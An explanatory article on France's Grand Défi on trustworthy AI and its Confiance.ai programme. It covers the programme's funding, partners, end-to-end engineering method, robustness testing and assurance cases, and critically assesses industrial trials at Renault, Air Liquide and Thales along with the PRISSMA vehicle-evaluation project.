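# France's Grand Défi on trustworthy AI and the Confiance.ai programme

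## What France launched, who took part and who paid

The Grand Défi on trustworthy AI was a French public programme to make systems that use artificial intelligence secure and reliable, and to certify them. A *grand défi*, or grand challenge, is a state investment programme for breakthrough technology, and France's Innovation Council chose this one in July 2018. The programme had three parts, covering technology, evaluation and standards. Most of the money went to the technology part, Confiance.ai (*confiance* is French for trust). Companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales worked on it with public research institutes from January 2021 to September 2024. They wanted methods and software tools for using machine learning in products whose failure can injure people. IRT SystemX, a technological research institute at Saclay, south of Paris, set up and ran Confiance.ai.

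### Why learned systems are hard to certify

Industries such as aviation and rail already know how to make ordinary software safe. Engineers write down the requirements, write code to meet each one, and then test the code or prove mathematically that it behaves as specified. This works because a person wrote every rule in the program, so another person can check the rule against the requirement. The Conseil de l'innovation (2018), or Innovation Council, counted real-time critical software and formal proof among France's strengths in the dossier for its first meeting. It wanted people to be able to trust AI as they had come to trust "classic" deterministic software.

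Machine learning makes the first step difficult because engineers use data to estimate a model rather than program one, as Julien Chiaroni, who directed the Grand Défi, explained in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle* (2021). For example, nobody writes the rule a camera system uses to distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs fit a large set of example images. Engineers then have no rule to check against a requirement, and often no complete requirement, because they use the examples instead.

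That leaves the statistical question of whether the examples represent the conditions in which people will use the product, whether they cover all of those conditions, and whether some cases appear so often that they bias the result. Chiaroni also asked which metrics an evaluator should use and how anyone could run enough tests. Simulation would help with the number of tests, but someone has to qualify the simulator and show that its tests are reproducible before a regulator can accept the results as evidence.

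Chiaroni mainly argues that engineers have to establish trust in the whole system, not just the algorithm. Such a system combines data, one or more algorithms, and the electronics that run them. A vision network can score well on its test images and still fail in a car, for example because the images didn't include heavy rain or because the version on the car's chip differs slightly from the one in the laboratory. The conditions of use can also change during the product's life. Chiaroni was making the case for a programme he was running, so the article is not a neutral survey. But the argument does not depend on who makes it, because a proof about the algorithm does not cover gaps in the test images or changes made to run it on the chip. The hope was that gathering evidence throughout design would reduce the testing needed at the end.

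A *critical system* is a product or service whose failure could seriously harm people or property. An autonomous car is one example, because a bad decision by it can kill. Chiaroni mentioned a Tesla whose guidance system was fooled into driving against the traffic. In this programme, *trustworthy AI* means AI whose makers can give evidence of properties such as robustness, explainability and safety in its intended use. By robustness, Chiaroni meant the ability to give correct answers even in unfamiliar situations or under malicious interference. He also asked for controllability, a guarantee that the system does what people expect of it and nothing else, and for ethical properties such as freedom from discriminatory bias.

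*Certification* is formal confirmation, usually by an independent body, that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The Grand Défi had a standards part because those requirements have to be set first. Chiaroni thought that whether an AI product needed certifying depended on the sector and the risk.

### From the AI strategy to a programme

President Emmanuel Macron presented France's national AI strategy at the Collège de France on 29 March 2018 (Ministère de l'Économie et des Finances, *France 2030*, 2021). The government had already created the Innovation and Industry Fund, which would finance grand challenges, on 15 January 2018. The fund had a nominal €10 billion, made up of €1.6 billion from selling shares in the energy company Engie and the carmaker Renault, and about €8.4 billion in shares of the electricity company EDF and the defence group Thales. The state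 planned to spend only the yield, which it estimated at 2.5%, or €250 million a year.

The Innovation Council, made up of six ministers and six outside members, chose two grand challenges at its first meeting, on 18 July 2018. Both were on AI, one for medical diagnosis and the other for trustworthy AI. By the Council's meeting of 13 December 2018, the state had picked a director for the trustworthy AI challenge, but the Council withheld the name until the candidate was free of an existing job (Conseil de l'innovation, 2018). It announced Chiaroni as director on 17 April 2019 (Conseil de l'innovation, 2019), and the working programme dates from that year onwards.

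Chiaroni came from CEA-List, where he had directed strategy and programmes. CEA-List is the digital technology institute of the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy research agency, which later became a founding partner of Confiance.ai. The Council had taken DARPA, the US defence research agency, as its model, and let each director choose the lines of research and how to fund them.

The challenge's focus shifted somewhat. In July 2018 the Council wrote mostly about transparency: auditing autonomous systems, detecting bias in combinations of algorithms and training data, making models explainable, and perhaps working on formal proof for learning software. It cited DARPA's Explainable AI programme as a parallel. By November 2019 the largest item was a set of technological building blocks for designing systems safely. This was closer to what manufacturers wanted, and they had been organising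 in the meantime.

On 3 July 2019 eight industrial companies signed a manifesto on AI for industry with the economy ministry. Dassault Aviation's *AI for Humanity* (2019) lists them as Air Liquide, Dassault Aviation, EDF, Renault, Safran, Thales, Total and Valeo. The companies' stated common interests included embedded systems, the use of AI in critical systems, trust, explainability "and even certifiability". In the ministry's press kit for the signing, *L'intelligence artificielle au service des entreprises*, Chiaroni said that many industrial sectors saw the lack of guarantees as one of the main obstacles to using AI in their future products.

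Two years later the Confiance.ai partners announced in their launch release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), that six of the eight signatories had joined. But the six they name include Airbus, which was not on the 2019 list. Only five of the original eight (Air Liquide, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo) were founding partners in July 2021. The manifesto was open to others, so Airbus may have signed later.

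### The three parts and who was responsible

The Conseil de l'innovation (2019) set out the structure in November 2019. It planned a technology project of about €45 million over four years, two or three projects to prepare the future "certifiers" of AI, and a project on standards. The General Secretariat for Investment, which manages large state investment programmes for the prime minister, had charge of the whole, and Chiaroni worked there as director. Below that level responsibility was divided:

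- **Technology.** IRT SystemX assembled and ran Confiance.ai.
- **Evaluation.** The first project covered autonomous mobility, in partnership with the ecology ministry. It became PRISSMA, and PRISSMA's *AI Grand Challenges* presents it as the centre of the second part.
- **Standards.** The state gave this work to AFNOR, France's national standards body. The energy association ATEE (2025) dates the mandate to May 2021, and Hub France IA (2024), an association of French AI organisations, describes a national strategy for AI standards as one of its tasks.

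The division closely follows Chiaroni's account of the problem, which was to design systems safely, learn to evaluate them, and write standards that could eventually be used to certify them.

The Council had expected the technology project to start in the first quarter of 2020, but work did not begin until January 2021. During the preparation, the partners spent nine months agreeing on a common roadmap.

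### The partners

The launch release of 1 July 2021 lists thirteen founders. Nine were companies: Air Liquide (industrial gases), Airbus, Atos and Sopra Steria (both IT services), Naval Group (warships), Renault, Safran (aircraft engines), Thales and Valeo (car parts). The other four were research bodies: the CEA, the national computer science institute Inria, IRT SystemX, and IRT Saint Exupéry, a technological research institute in Toulouse. Five of the companies (Airbus, Atos, Renault, Safran and Thales) were already on the Council's July 2018 list of possible partners.

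When IRT SystemX invited laboratories to join in December 2020, its *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2020) listed a fourteenth industrial member, EDF. Seven months later EDF was no longer on the list, and the partners gave no reason in the launch release. Energy was still among the announced fields of application.

Other organisations joined through two open calls. The call to laboratories ran from 10 December 2020 to 25 January 2021 and limited proposals to three pages. A laboratory could do a one-off study under contract, or it could supervise a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher employed by SystemX, with the programme paying for the supervision. The call to start-ups and small companies ran from 1 July to 3 September 2021.

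By October 2021, eleven laboratories had joined the programme through its first call, the partners reported in *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021). The programme had nine doctoral theses and four postdoctoral posts. Apsys, Numalis, the aerospace research agency ONERA and the national metrology and testing laboratory LNE had also joined. The partners expected to number more than forty by the end of the year.

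Published counts of the final membership differ, and the record supports no figure more exact than between forty and fifty partners. In March 2024, CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024) gave 25 industrial partners (ten large groups and fifteen start-ups) and 17 academic ones, a total of 42, but it also mentions "nearly fifty partners". The larger figure may include bodies that fit neither category, or members that had joined and since left.

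### How the work was organised

Confiance.ai had project teams at two sites, Saclay and Toulouse, and seven projects. The December 2020 call describes two that supported all the others:

1. integration of the tools, and the industrial use cases for testing them;
2. processes and methods, meaning a revision of classical algorithm, software and systems engineering to take in AI.

Five more developed tools and methods:

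3. characterising AI components, for example their robustness, and detecting abnormal data while a system is running;
4. designing AI so that trust comes from the way engineers build it;
5. managing data and knowledge, including how well a dataset covers the conditions of use;
6. integration, verification, validation and qualification, as steps towards certification;
7. embedded AI, where size, weight, energy and response time all constrain the design.

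The list reflects Chiaroni's whole-system argument. Only projects 3 and 4 deal mainly with the algorithm, and the rest deal with data, hardware, testing, or the engineering process around them. Industry led the programme, and SystemX reserved up to 20% of the budget for academic contributions, which would be at most €9 million out of €45 million. The plan was to deliver integrated tools every year so that the companies could start using results before the programme ended.

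### Who paid

Two sums recur in the documents, €30 million and €45 million, and their authors do not always attach them to the same thing.

The Council used the €45 million figure for the technology project in November 2019, and the partners used it in 2021 as the budget of Confiance.ai for 2021–2024. The sources are less consistent about the €30 million. It began as a standard allocation, when the Conseil de l'innovation (2018) put the funding of each grand challenge at around that amount in December 2018. In the December 2020 call, SystemX likewise put the overall funding of the Grand Défi at €30 million over four years, with contributions from companies and research institutes on top. But in the July 2021 release, Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, then minister delegate for transport, said that the state's Investments for the Future programme (PIA in French) put €30 million into Confiance.ai itself.

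€45 million seems to have been the full cost of Confiance.ai, with the state paying up to €30 million and the partners contributing the rest, at least €15 million, in cash or staff time. None of these documents gives this split, so the €15 million is calculated by subtraction.

The other two parts are where the versions collide. If €30 million was the public money for the entire Grand Défi, Confiance.ai cannot have received all of it, because evaluation and standards drew on public money as well:

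| Part | Sum on record | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology (Confiance.ai) | €45 million budget | the split between state and partners |
| Evaluation (PRISSMA) | about €10 million over three years, planned in 2019 | the final cost and the state's share |
| Standards (AFNOR) | €1.2 million of state money | any contribution from others |

The trade publication ActuIA gives the figure for standards and attributes the money to the PIA and France Relance, the 2020 recovery plan. Part of it may therefore have been added to the original allocation. For evaluation, PRISSMA's *Research and Investment Platform for the Safety and Security of Autonomous Mobility* names the Innovation and Industry Fund as a co-financer, so the Fund paid only part of the cost. Either the state spent a few million more than €30 million across the three parts, or Djebbari credited Confiance.ai with the allocation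 for the whole Grand Défi. In either case, Confiance.ai got most of the €30 million, and public money covered at most two thirds of the programme's budget.

The partners announced more than 300 full-time equivalents, which probably describes the total person-years of work over the whole programme rather than the number of people working at any one time. Spread over 300 person-years, the €45 million budget comes to €150,000 each, which is believable. If 300 people had worked full time for four years, it would come to €37,500 per person per year, too little for engineers and researchers in France once employers' costs are included, unless the companies paid a good deal of salary outside the budget.

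Documents give different names for the programme that paid. The Council named the Innovation and Industry Fund and Djebbari the PIA, while CEA-List credited France 2030, an investment plan that Macron announced in October 2021, nine months after work had begun. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, found that funding was unclear beyond this programme too. It put the state's spending on the first phase of the AI strategy at €1.3 billion and identified gaps in how the state had tracked it.

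## The engineering methods and tools that Confiance.ai produced

The partners' €45 million paid for a method for engineering machine-learning components and a catalogue of software tools for applying it. They called the method "end-to-end" because it runs from the first description of a task to the monitoring of the finished product. Engineers already had international standards for ordinary systems and software. But *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, a 2024 paper by Awadid, Robert and Langlois, said there was still no detailed guide to developing a critical system that contains machine learning. The paper attributed this to weak links between systems engineers and machine-learning engineers, and to technology that was changing too fast for anyone to have formally described its processes.

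The outline of the method came from draft standards, and the details came from the programme's own researchers. The method's developers drew each activity as a set of linked diagrams in Capella, a modelling tool. An engineer can start from the whole development cycle and zoom in on a single test.

### The method, step by step

Systems engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down one side from the requirements for the whole product to those for each part, then back up the other side, testing each part and finally the whole. Confiance.ai turned the V into a W for machine learning because engineers have to evaluate the trained model before building it into product software, then test it again.

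For a hypothetical delivery van with a camera that detects pedestrians, the engineers start by specifying the task and the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. This might be town streets below 50 km/h, by day or under street lights, without snow. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) says that requirements for the model, with numerical tolerances, and requirements for the data should follow. Each demand the van's designers make of the detector has to lead to at least one of these requirements. If the engineers add a requirement of their own, they record the reason and pass it to the people assessing the van's safety. The evidence from this step is a chain of requirements that a reviewer can trace from the van down to the model.

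In *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, a 2024 survey from the programme, Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues complained that many developers of prototypes either never describe the domain or define it loosely as whatever the training data cover. The loose definition makes the next step pointless, since any dataset covers a domain defined by that dataset.

In that step the engineers describe the domain as a list of attributes, such as lighting, rain, distance and clothing. They then collect images that cover the range of each attribute and include rare combinations. They divide the images into a training set, a validation set for adjusting the model's settings, and a test set held back for the final assessment. They should end up with a dataset specification and measurements of how well the data meet it.

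Next they choose a type of model, train it and compare versions. Mattioli and colleagues suggested treating the data, the model's structure and even its learned parameters as detailed requirements, because together they determine what the detector does. In practice, this means recording which data and settings produced each version and how it scored.

Evaluation then checks the chosen model against its tolerances for accuracy and for properties such as robustness and bias. The evidence is a set of test results and any gaps they reveal. The weakness of this testing is that a valid demonstration might take millions of samples in the worst case, because so many factors can influence the model. In 2022 Mattioli and colleagues thought formal proof and simulation were promising ways around this problem, but still at an early stage of research. They also wanted quality checks at every step, because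 a bad output may come from the data, the training code or the underlying software library.

The model then has to run on the van's own chip, which may have little memory or power. Engineers may shrink the model by removing connections or storing its numbers less precisely, and the software they write for the chip can introduce errors of its own. In Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (January 2026), the remedy is to rerun the test data on the target hardware. The engineers also measure the longest time a computation can take, the memory it uses and the power it draws. These results should show that their laboratory findings still hold on the chip.

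Once the van is on the road, monitoring software looks for departures from expected behaviour. Awadid and colleagues' survey describes a design that combines checks on the recent past, the present and the near future, then applies rules to choose a safe output. Engineers can also use the records from service as evidence and to retrain the model.

### Trustworthiness attributes and how to score them

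The programme's researchers broke trustworthiness down into attributes that someone could assess separately, and they regrouped these attributes more than once. The poster for Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues' *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms* sorted them by engineering discipline in 2022, with robustness under safety and cybersecurity. A year later Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, used four groups: technology, interaction with people, ethics, and intermediaries such as certifiers. They admitted that some placements were arbitrary, as explainability belongs under both ethics and interaction. The 2024 survey has six main attributes:

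| Attribute | What it covers | Example of a measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data, information and knowledge quality | completeness, correctness, diversity, representativeness | share of data items that are not missing |
| Operability | how well the system works in production | recall: the share of real pedestrians that it finds |
| Dependability | availability, reliability, safety, security, maintainability | uptime divided by uptime plus downtime |
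| Robustness | performance with disturbed or abnormal inputs | fall in accuracy after adding noise |
| Explainability and interpretability | whether people can understand the system, and whether explanations match its behaviour | gap between the explanation's predictions and the model's on similar inputs |
| Human control | oversight, usability, privacy, fundamental rights | largely human judgement |

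Each attribute divides into narrower ones until an assessor reaches something observable, which may be a number or a required piece of proof. Uncertainty is not one of the six headings, though it has its own heading in the programme's tool catalogue. The survey covers one part of it, calibration, under operability. If a well-calibrated pedestrian detector gives a probability of 90% on each of 100 images, about 90 of them should contain a pedestrian.

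Combining the measures is harder, because they have different units. In the 2023 paper, Mattioli and colleagues proposed converting each measurement xᵢ into a satisfaction score uᵢ(xᵢ) between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the property is absent and 1 that the system fully satisfies the criterion. A function F then combines the scores:

u(x) = F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ))

The simplest choice for F is a weighted sum, but it treats the attributes as independent, so a very high score on one can make up for a very low score on another. The paper suggests the Choquet integral instead, which also weights combinations of attributes.

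In an invented example, system A scores 0.9 for robustness and 0.1 for explainability, and system B scores 0.5 for both. A weighted sum with equal weights gives each system 0.5. Suppose the buyer instead assigns a weight of 0.3 to either attribute alone and 1 to the two together. The Choquet integral then counts in full the score that both attributes reach, and multiplies any excess on one of them by 0.3. A gets 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.34, while B still gets 0.5.

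In 2023 the researchers called this part of the work unfinished. In *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (2024), Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues tried another way of combining scores for robustness, uncertainty and monitoring. They used tropical algebra, which replaces addition with taking a maximum or minimum, and multiplication with addition. The programme therefore had candidate formulas but no settled trust score. Any such score also depends on the stakeholders' weights, so two careful assessors could get different totals from the same tests.

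### A robustness test in full

Awadid, Robert and Langlois used robustness as their most detailed example of the method. Their diagrams narrow from the full cycle to the evaluation of the trained model, then to its robustness, and finally to a test with disturbed inputs. Because formal verification is resource-intensive, the programme recommends testing first and attempting a mathematical proof only if the results are satisfactory. A proof is sometimes not feasible because the model is too complex, the inputs have too many dimensions, or the verification tools do not support that type of model.

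Awadid and Robert gave the test procedure in a paper for Görge, Haedecke and colleagues' *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments* (2025). Before it can begin, someone has to state the robustness requirement as a maximum loss of performance under a given strength of disturbance. Suppose that the van's model only has to say whether an image contains a pedestrian, and that its accuracy may fall by at most 3 percentage points when the images are 20% darker. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The engineer then goes through four steps:

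1. Record the type of problem, the type of data and the disturbance: here classification, images and lower brightness.
2. Choose a suitable tool from the catalogue.
3. Use it to darken the test images and run the model on them. The model gets 960 of the 1,000 original images right, and 941 of the darkened ones.
4. Compare the two results. Accuracy has fallen from 96.0% to 94.1%, a loss of 1.9 points, so the model meets the requirement.

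If the model had got only 925 darkened images right, the loss would have been 3.5 points, slightly over the limit. The engineer could then reduce the darkening until the model passed, perhaps at 15%. That result would be useful, but the model would still have failed the 20% requirement. With 700 right, the engineer would stop and report the failure. Awadid and Robert didn't specify a threshold between "slightly" and "significantly" over the limit, so a careful team would set one before seeing the results.

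The test compares totals, which can hide changes in the model's answers on individual images. A score of 941 could mean that 30 answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. The model would then have changed its answer on 41 images, although its score fell by only 19.

*Local robustness* is a stricter property, and it applies to one input at a time. A model M is locally robust at an input x if its output stays the same for every input x′ within distance ε of x:

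d(x, x′) ≤ ε ⇒ M(x′) = M(x)

The 2023 paper on attributes uses the same definition, with δ in place of ε. The word "every" matters in this definition, as a toy example shows. Suppose an image has two pixels, both with brightness 0.50, and distance is the largest change to either pixel. The model outputs "pedestrian" unless the second pixel is more than 0.15 brighter than the first. Darkening both pixels equally keeps the difference between them at zero, so the model passes a darkening test at every strength. But changing the pixels to 0.41 and 0.59 moves each by only 0.09 and flips the output, so the model is not locally robust at ε = 0.10.

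A proof is easy here. Within distance ε, the difference between the pixels can grow to at most 2ε, so the answer cannot change if ε is 0.075 or less. Verifying a neural network on real photographs takes so much computation because a photograph has far more pixels and the network has no such simple rule.

A successful proof covers only the neighbourhoods of the images that the engineers chose. It does not cover a pedestrian unlike any in the test set, or a disturbance that changes an image by more than ε. It also does not show that the model's answer is right, because a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout a neighbourhood is locally robust there.

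*Global robustness* is meant to go further, but the programme's researchers used the term in two ways. In the 2023 paper, it extends the comparison of nearby inputs to the whole dataset, which according to the paper may be infeasible to verify. In the 2024 survey, it means coping with abnormal or unknown inputs. A buyer told that a model is "globally robust" would need to ask which meaning is intended.

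Awadid and Robert list seven supporting tools. One runs adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to mislead the model. AIMOS imitates camera faults such as vibration, dead pixels and poor focus. Four others apply noise or similar corruptions to images or to measurements taken over time. The seventh adds watermarks that help owners prove a model is theirs, which has little to do with how well a detector works in conditions such as rain. The programme tried the process on industrial cases, but the partners kept the detailed results confidential, so outsiders can examine the procedure but not how well it performed.

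### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. In their 2022 paper, Mattioli and colleagues stressed that the argument holds for a defined application in a defined environment. For the van, the claim might be that the detector is reliable in its domain. An engineer could break it into five smaller claims:

- The domain description includes every relevant condition that the van will meet. Road surveys, accident records and expert review would support this.
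- The training and test data cover that domain. The evidence is the dataset specification and the quality measurements.
- The model stays within its error limits on new images and on disturbed ones, as the test results and any proofs should show.
- The version on the van's chip performs as well as the laboratory version. Engineers support this with repeat tests on the chip.
- The monitor notices when the van leaves its domain, and the van responds safely. The evidence comes from trials outside the domain.

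This lets a reviewer dispute each claim separately, but the claims depend on one another more than they appear to. If nobody thought to include wheelchair users in the domain description, for example, the training and test images may both lack them. The coverage report can still show 100%, because it counts only the listed conditions, so all the evidence looks good even though the main claim is false.

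The argument can also fail in more ordinary ways. Test images may have leaked into the training set, or the evidence may come from an earlier version of the model. The argument may also omit any claim about a dirty lens, or use the word "reliable" without giving an error rate.

Mattioli and colleagues also looked at the US Federal Aviation Administration's attempt to find a minimum set of properties for certification. By 2019 the agency had settled on three: the intended functions are correct and complete, the product implements them correctly, and any part that the intended functions do not require has no unacceptable effect on safety. Mattioli and colleagues judged these properties too abstract to use without refinement. The third is particularly hard to apply to a neural network, because engineers can rarely identify the parts that serve no required function.

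### What the programme published

The partners issued two white papers, both titled *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*. The 2022 edition presented early results, including use cases, a first version of the development pipeline and the taxonomy of attributes. The 2024 edition, with Michel Morvan as publication director, sums up the whole programme. The teams spent the first year surveying existing research and tools, then worked on industrial use cases, software components and guidelines.

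In March 2024 the partners opened a public website, the "body of knowledge", with the method and open-source components. *ML System Engineering Supported by a Body of Knowledge*, by Mattioli, Tachet and colleagues, describes how they built it. They gathered definitions and practices from standards, research projects and scientific papers, wrote new definitions where existing ones did not fit, and had engineers from several disciplines review the result. They stored it as a knowledge graph, a network of concepts joined by named relations, so that users can search for connections as well as words.

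IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists nine functional sets of components:

- engineering the system from start to finish;
- looking after data throughout its life;
- keeping track of models and components as they change;
- evaluating components;
- deploying them;
- managing the system in operation;
- robustness;
- explainability;
- measuring uncertainty.

The programme produced about 120 documents and evaluated more than 60 components, about 30 of which its own teams had developed. Some of the programme's tools rely on outside code. The adversarial attack tool, for instance, uses an open-source library from IBM.

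IRT SystemX wrote of "numerous" open-source components but gave no count, and it is unclear how many were still maintained in 2026. Thales credited the body of knowledge for a diagram in its January 2026 paper and linked to the site, so at least one founding partner was still using it as a reference. This is weak evidence that the software was maintained, because a diagram, unlike most testing tools, stays useful without updates.

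The "end-to-end" method was still incomplete in 2024. Early that year, Awadid and colleagues reported that it did not yet cover every engineering step. The teams had tried each technique separately on a use case, but had not yet tried several in sequence on the same one. In March, IRT SystemX described Renault's weld-inspection trial as the first end-to-end evaluation. Awadid and Robert presented their robustness paper at a symposium that opened on 30 September 2024, just as the programme ended. In it, they still described the website as under development and the inclusion of their robustness process as future work.

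The programme also did not address generative AI as a topic. The second white paper acknowledges this but holds that some results carry over, citing image generation and a language-processing use case. Checks on data quality or on behaviour under disturbance probably transfer. Much of the rest assumes a bounded domain and a correct answer for each input, an assumption that holds for a pedestrian detector but not for an open-ended chatbot. The partners left large language models, hybrid AI and the cybersecurity of AI-based critical systems to later projects.

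### How Thales has developed the lifecycle

In its January 2026 paper, Thales kept the W-shaped development cycle but assigned each of its two Vs to different hardware. In the first V, engineers specify, train and verify the model on development computers. In the second, they implement it on the target hardware and repeat the tests there. They define the domain both by refining the conditions set for the whole system and by analysing the data.

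Thales also extended the lifecycle beyond machine learning to symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge and rules for a program to reason with. It considers existing certification standards adequate for simple rule-based systems, but wants the new lifecycle to be used for complex reasoning engines. For hybrid systems, which combine rules with learning, engineers have to test each part and how the parts interact.

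The larger change comes after delivery, when Thales expects *runtime assurance* (checks and corrective action while a system operates) to make up for some of the limits of evidence gathered during design. If the software detects an anomaly, it might alert the operator, switch to a backup or reduce the system's functions. The checks use computing power and energy, which a small drone may be unable to spare.

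Thales also acknowledges a problem with the W. An enemy can cover its tanks with vegetation overnight, and a target-recognition model that worked the day before may start to miss them. Engineers then need to update the model quickly, but Thales considers it infeasible, given the time and cost, to repeat the entire lifecycle for each update. It proposes qualifying the changes in increments and says that industry and the certification authorities still have to work out how. The problem matters for civilian products too, and Thales gives the example of delivery drones that meet unexpected construction sites. The paper is a company's account of its own approach and has no trial results.

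## Industrial trials, outside audits and what followed the programme

The partners tried the Confiance.ai method and tools on more than a dozen of their own industrial problems, from automatic aircraft landing to predictive maintenance, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). The Association is the non-profit that took over the programme's results. In March 2024 the partners presented three of the trials in public: Renault's inspection of welds, Air Liquide's counting of gas bottles and Thales' detection of objects in aerial images.

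### Renault's welds

Renault wanted a system that could judge from a photograph whether a weld on a vehicle chassis was sound. Human operators do this job because of the legal side of user safety, according to *Renault Welding inspection*, from the European Trustworthy AI Foundation (another name for the Association). Renault had already found that an AI system was feasible, but its quality managers were reluctant to use one at stations where an operator did the checking, especially for critical welds.

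The trial was therefore more about evidence than performance. The programme's teams used their tools to evaluate the system's robustness, explanations and monitoring. In its March 2024 account, IRT SystemX gave no scores and did not say whether the managers had changed their minds.

The system classifies each weld as OK, KO (defective) or unknown. An operator reviews every weld marked KO or unknown, so the dangerous mistake is to call a defective weld OK. Renault also defined the conditions in which the system should work. The photograph must be neither too dark nor too bright, and the weld may be rotated by up to 10 degrees or shifted by up to 5 millimetres. Outside those limits, the system should answer "unknown".

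Renault's dataset has about 114,000 photographs of twelve types of weld, and 1.4% of them show a defect. A program that labelled every photograph OK would be right 98.6% of the time but miss all of the roughly 1,600 defects. Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, so the specification makes avoiding missed defects a primary objective.

The labels are also a problem. Experts labelled some of the photographs and operators labelled others, but the Foundation gives inconsistent human inspection as one reason for automating the job. If a system spotted a defect that the operator had missed, the scoring would count it as an error.

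In 2025 SystemX ran a public competition on welding quality detection, with Renault's support and €8,000 in prizes (*Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai*, 2025). Entrants received 22,753 photographs of three types of weld (*Dataset Description*). Under the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, the organisers scored six attributes, weighted them between 0.05 and 0.30, and combined them into one trust score. The European Trustworthy AI Association reported that this score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions.

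The increase is hard to interpret because the Association did not say which system had scored 30. It may have been the organisers' own reference solution, which they described in *How to build your AI component* as naive and only a teaching example. If so, the 55-point gain was measured against a weak baseline.

The test was also small for a safety claim. The protocol measures basic performance on 20% of the data, or about 4,550 photographs. If 1.4% of those show a defect, the test includes about 64 defects. A system that found all 64 could still miss almost 5% of defects in general, at the usual 95% confidence level. Renault requires that a defective weld never pass as OK, and even a perfect result on this test would fall far short of demonstrating that.

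### Air Liquide's gas bottles

Air Liquide uses cameras and an AI model to count its stock of bottles outdoors. It had trained the model mostly on sunny daytime images, and the counts were noticeably worse at night and in bad weather. SystemX developed NeuralDE, an open-source library it presents in *Boosting AI model performance in adverse conditions* (2025), to correct the images without changing the model. The software removes raindrops and snowflakes and turns night scenes into daytime ones before the model counts the bottles.

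This halved the counting error at night and brought precision above 98%, IRT SystemX wrote in a 2025 brochure. It did not give the number of images or the error rate before the change. If "precision" means 100% minus the counting error, the error fell from less than 4% to less than 2%, a useful improvement but only of about two percentage points. If SystemX used the word in its technical sense, meaning the share of detected bottles that are real, the 98% does not account for bottles that the system failed to detect.

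SystemX reported no comparison between NeuralDE and a model retrained on night images, which would be the natural alternative. NeuralDE could still be the better choice if it saves Air Liquide from collecting and labelling thousands of new pictures. A tool that redraws a scene can also make mistakes, such as adding a bottle or painting over one. For Air Liquide, this would mean a wrong stock figure, which is a nuisance but unlikely to hurt anyone, so the trial with the clearest published result did not really test a critical system.

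### Thales' aerial images

Thales' engineers worked on an algorithm that detects objects of interest in aerial images. They checked that it was correct, added synthetic images to the training data, and used the programme's attributes and scores to measure and monitor its performance. SystemX called these "initial steps" towards industrial use and published no figures. Two years later, Thales' *Trustworthy AI* (2026) listed "first concrete applications" of the programme's work at the company, which involved explaining what object detectors do. The claim is modest for a company that says it has AI in more than a hundred products and services.

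### What the trials can show

The three trials show that engineers could apply the methods to real industrial data, including blur, rain and bad labels. This was worth testing because a method that looks good in theory can be unusable in a factory.

These trials do not show whether the methods made any product safer. To test that, the partners could have compared a team that used the method with one that worked as before, or taken a product through certification, but they reported doing neither. They also chose which trials to present and were unlikely to include one that went badly.

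The partners stressed cooperation. Juliette Mattioli of Thales, who chaired the steering committee, said the programme had got manufacturers, scientists, data scientists and engineers to work together. The claim is plausible, and it matters because the programme's researchers had seen weak links between these disciplines as part of the problem. The partners also said they had rethought their engineering to include AI and had advanced its use in critical systems. Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide, who chaired the executive committee, added that many scientific and technological challenges remained.

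The evidence of routine use comes mainly from SystemX's 2025 brochure:

- **NeuralDE.** Air Liquide has deployed it in its production chain, according to Martin Gonzalez, who led the robustness project at SystemX.
- **DQM**, a library that measures data quality. Naval Group and Valeo have built it into their engineering methods.
- **DebiAI**, a tool for exploring datasets and finding bias. Thales and Safran provided use cases for testing it.
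- **TADkit**, which looks for anomalies in measurements over time. The teams applied its components to cases from Air Liquide and Naval Group, but SystemX put its technological maturity at level 3, which on the usual nine-level scale means an experimental proof of concept.

Air Liquide's deployment is the best candidate for an example of routine use. But the claim comes from the institute that developed the tool, and the institute didn't give the number of sites, length of service or error rate in operation. Two companies have included DQM in their methods, but this is weaker evidence because a company can adopt a method without many of its engineers following it. SystemX also mentions scientific papers on TADkit and DQM. Peer review is useful, but it doesn't show a buyer how a tool performs at a particular plant.

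### PRISSMA and automated vehicles

PRISSMA, the Grand Défi's evaluation project for autonomous mobility, proposed a platform to bring together everything needed for *homologation*, the official approval of a vehicle, and for validating the vehicle in the place where it would run. PRISSMA set three objectives:

1. identify the safety and security goals for automated mobility and develop full procedures for checking that a commercial service is reliable;
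2. provide shared concepts for these complex systems that other countries could also use;
3. help France prepare to host one of the European testing facilities planned for autonomous mobility.

PRISSMA concentrated on shuttles and small automated robots, or "droids". It could build on France's existing approval strategy for shuttles, but the droids needed a new one. For both, the plan was to get as much as possible from simulation, especially to find critical scenarios, and to supplement it with tests on closed sites and in real surroundings.

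PRISSMA was also meant to assess the road infrastructure and the supervision of the vehicles. This is sensible, because a shuttle that relies on roadside sensors may be safe at one junction but unsafe at the next. The intended result was a reference framework or a label to complement existing certification.

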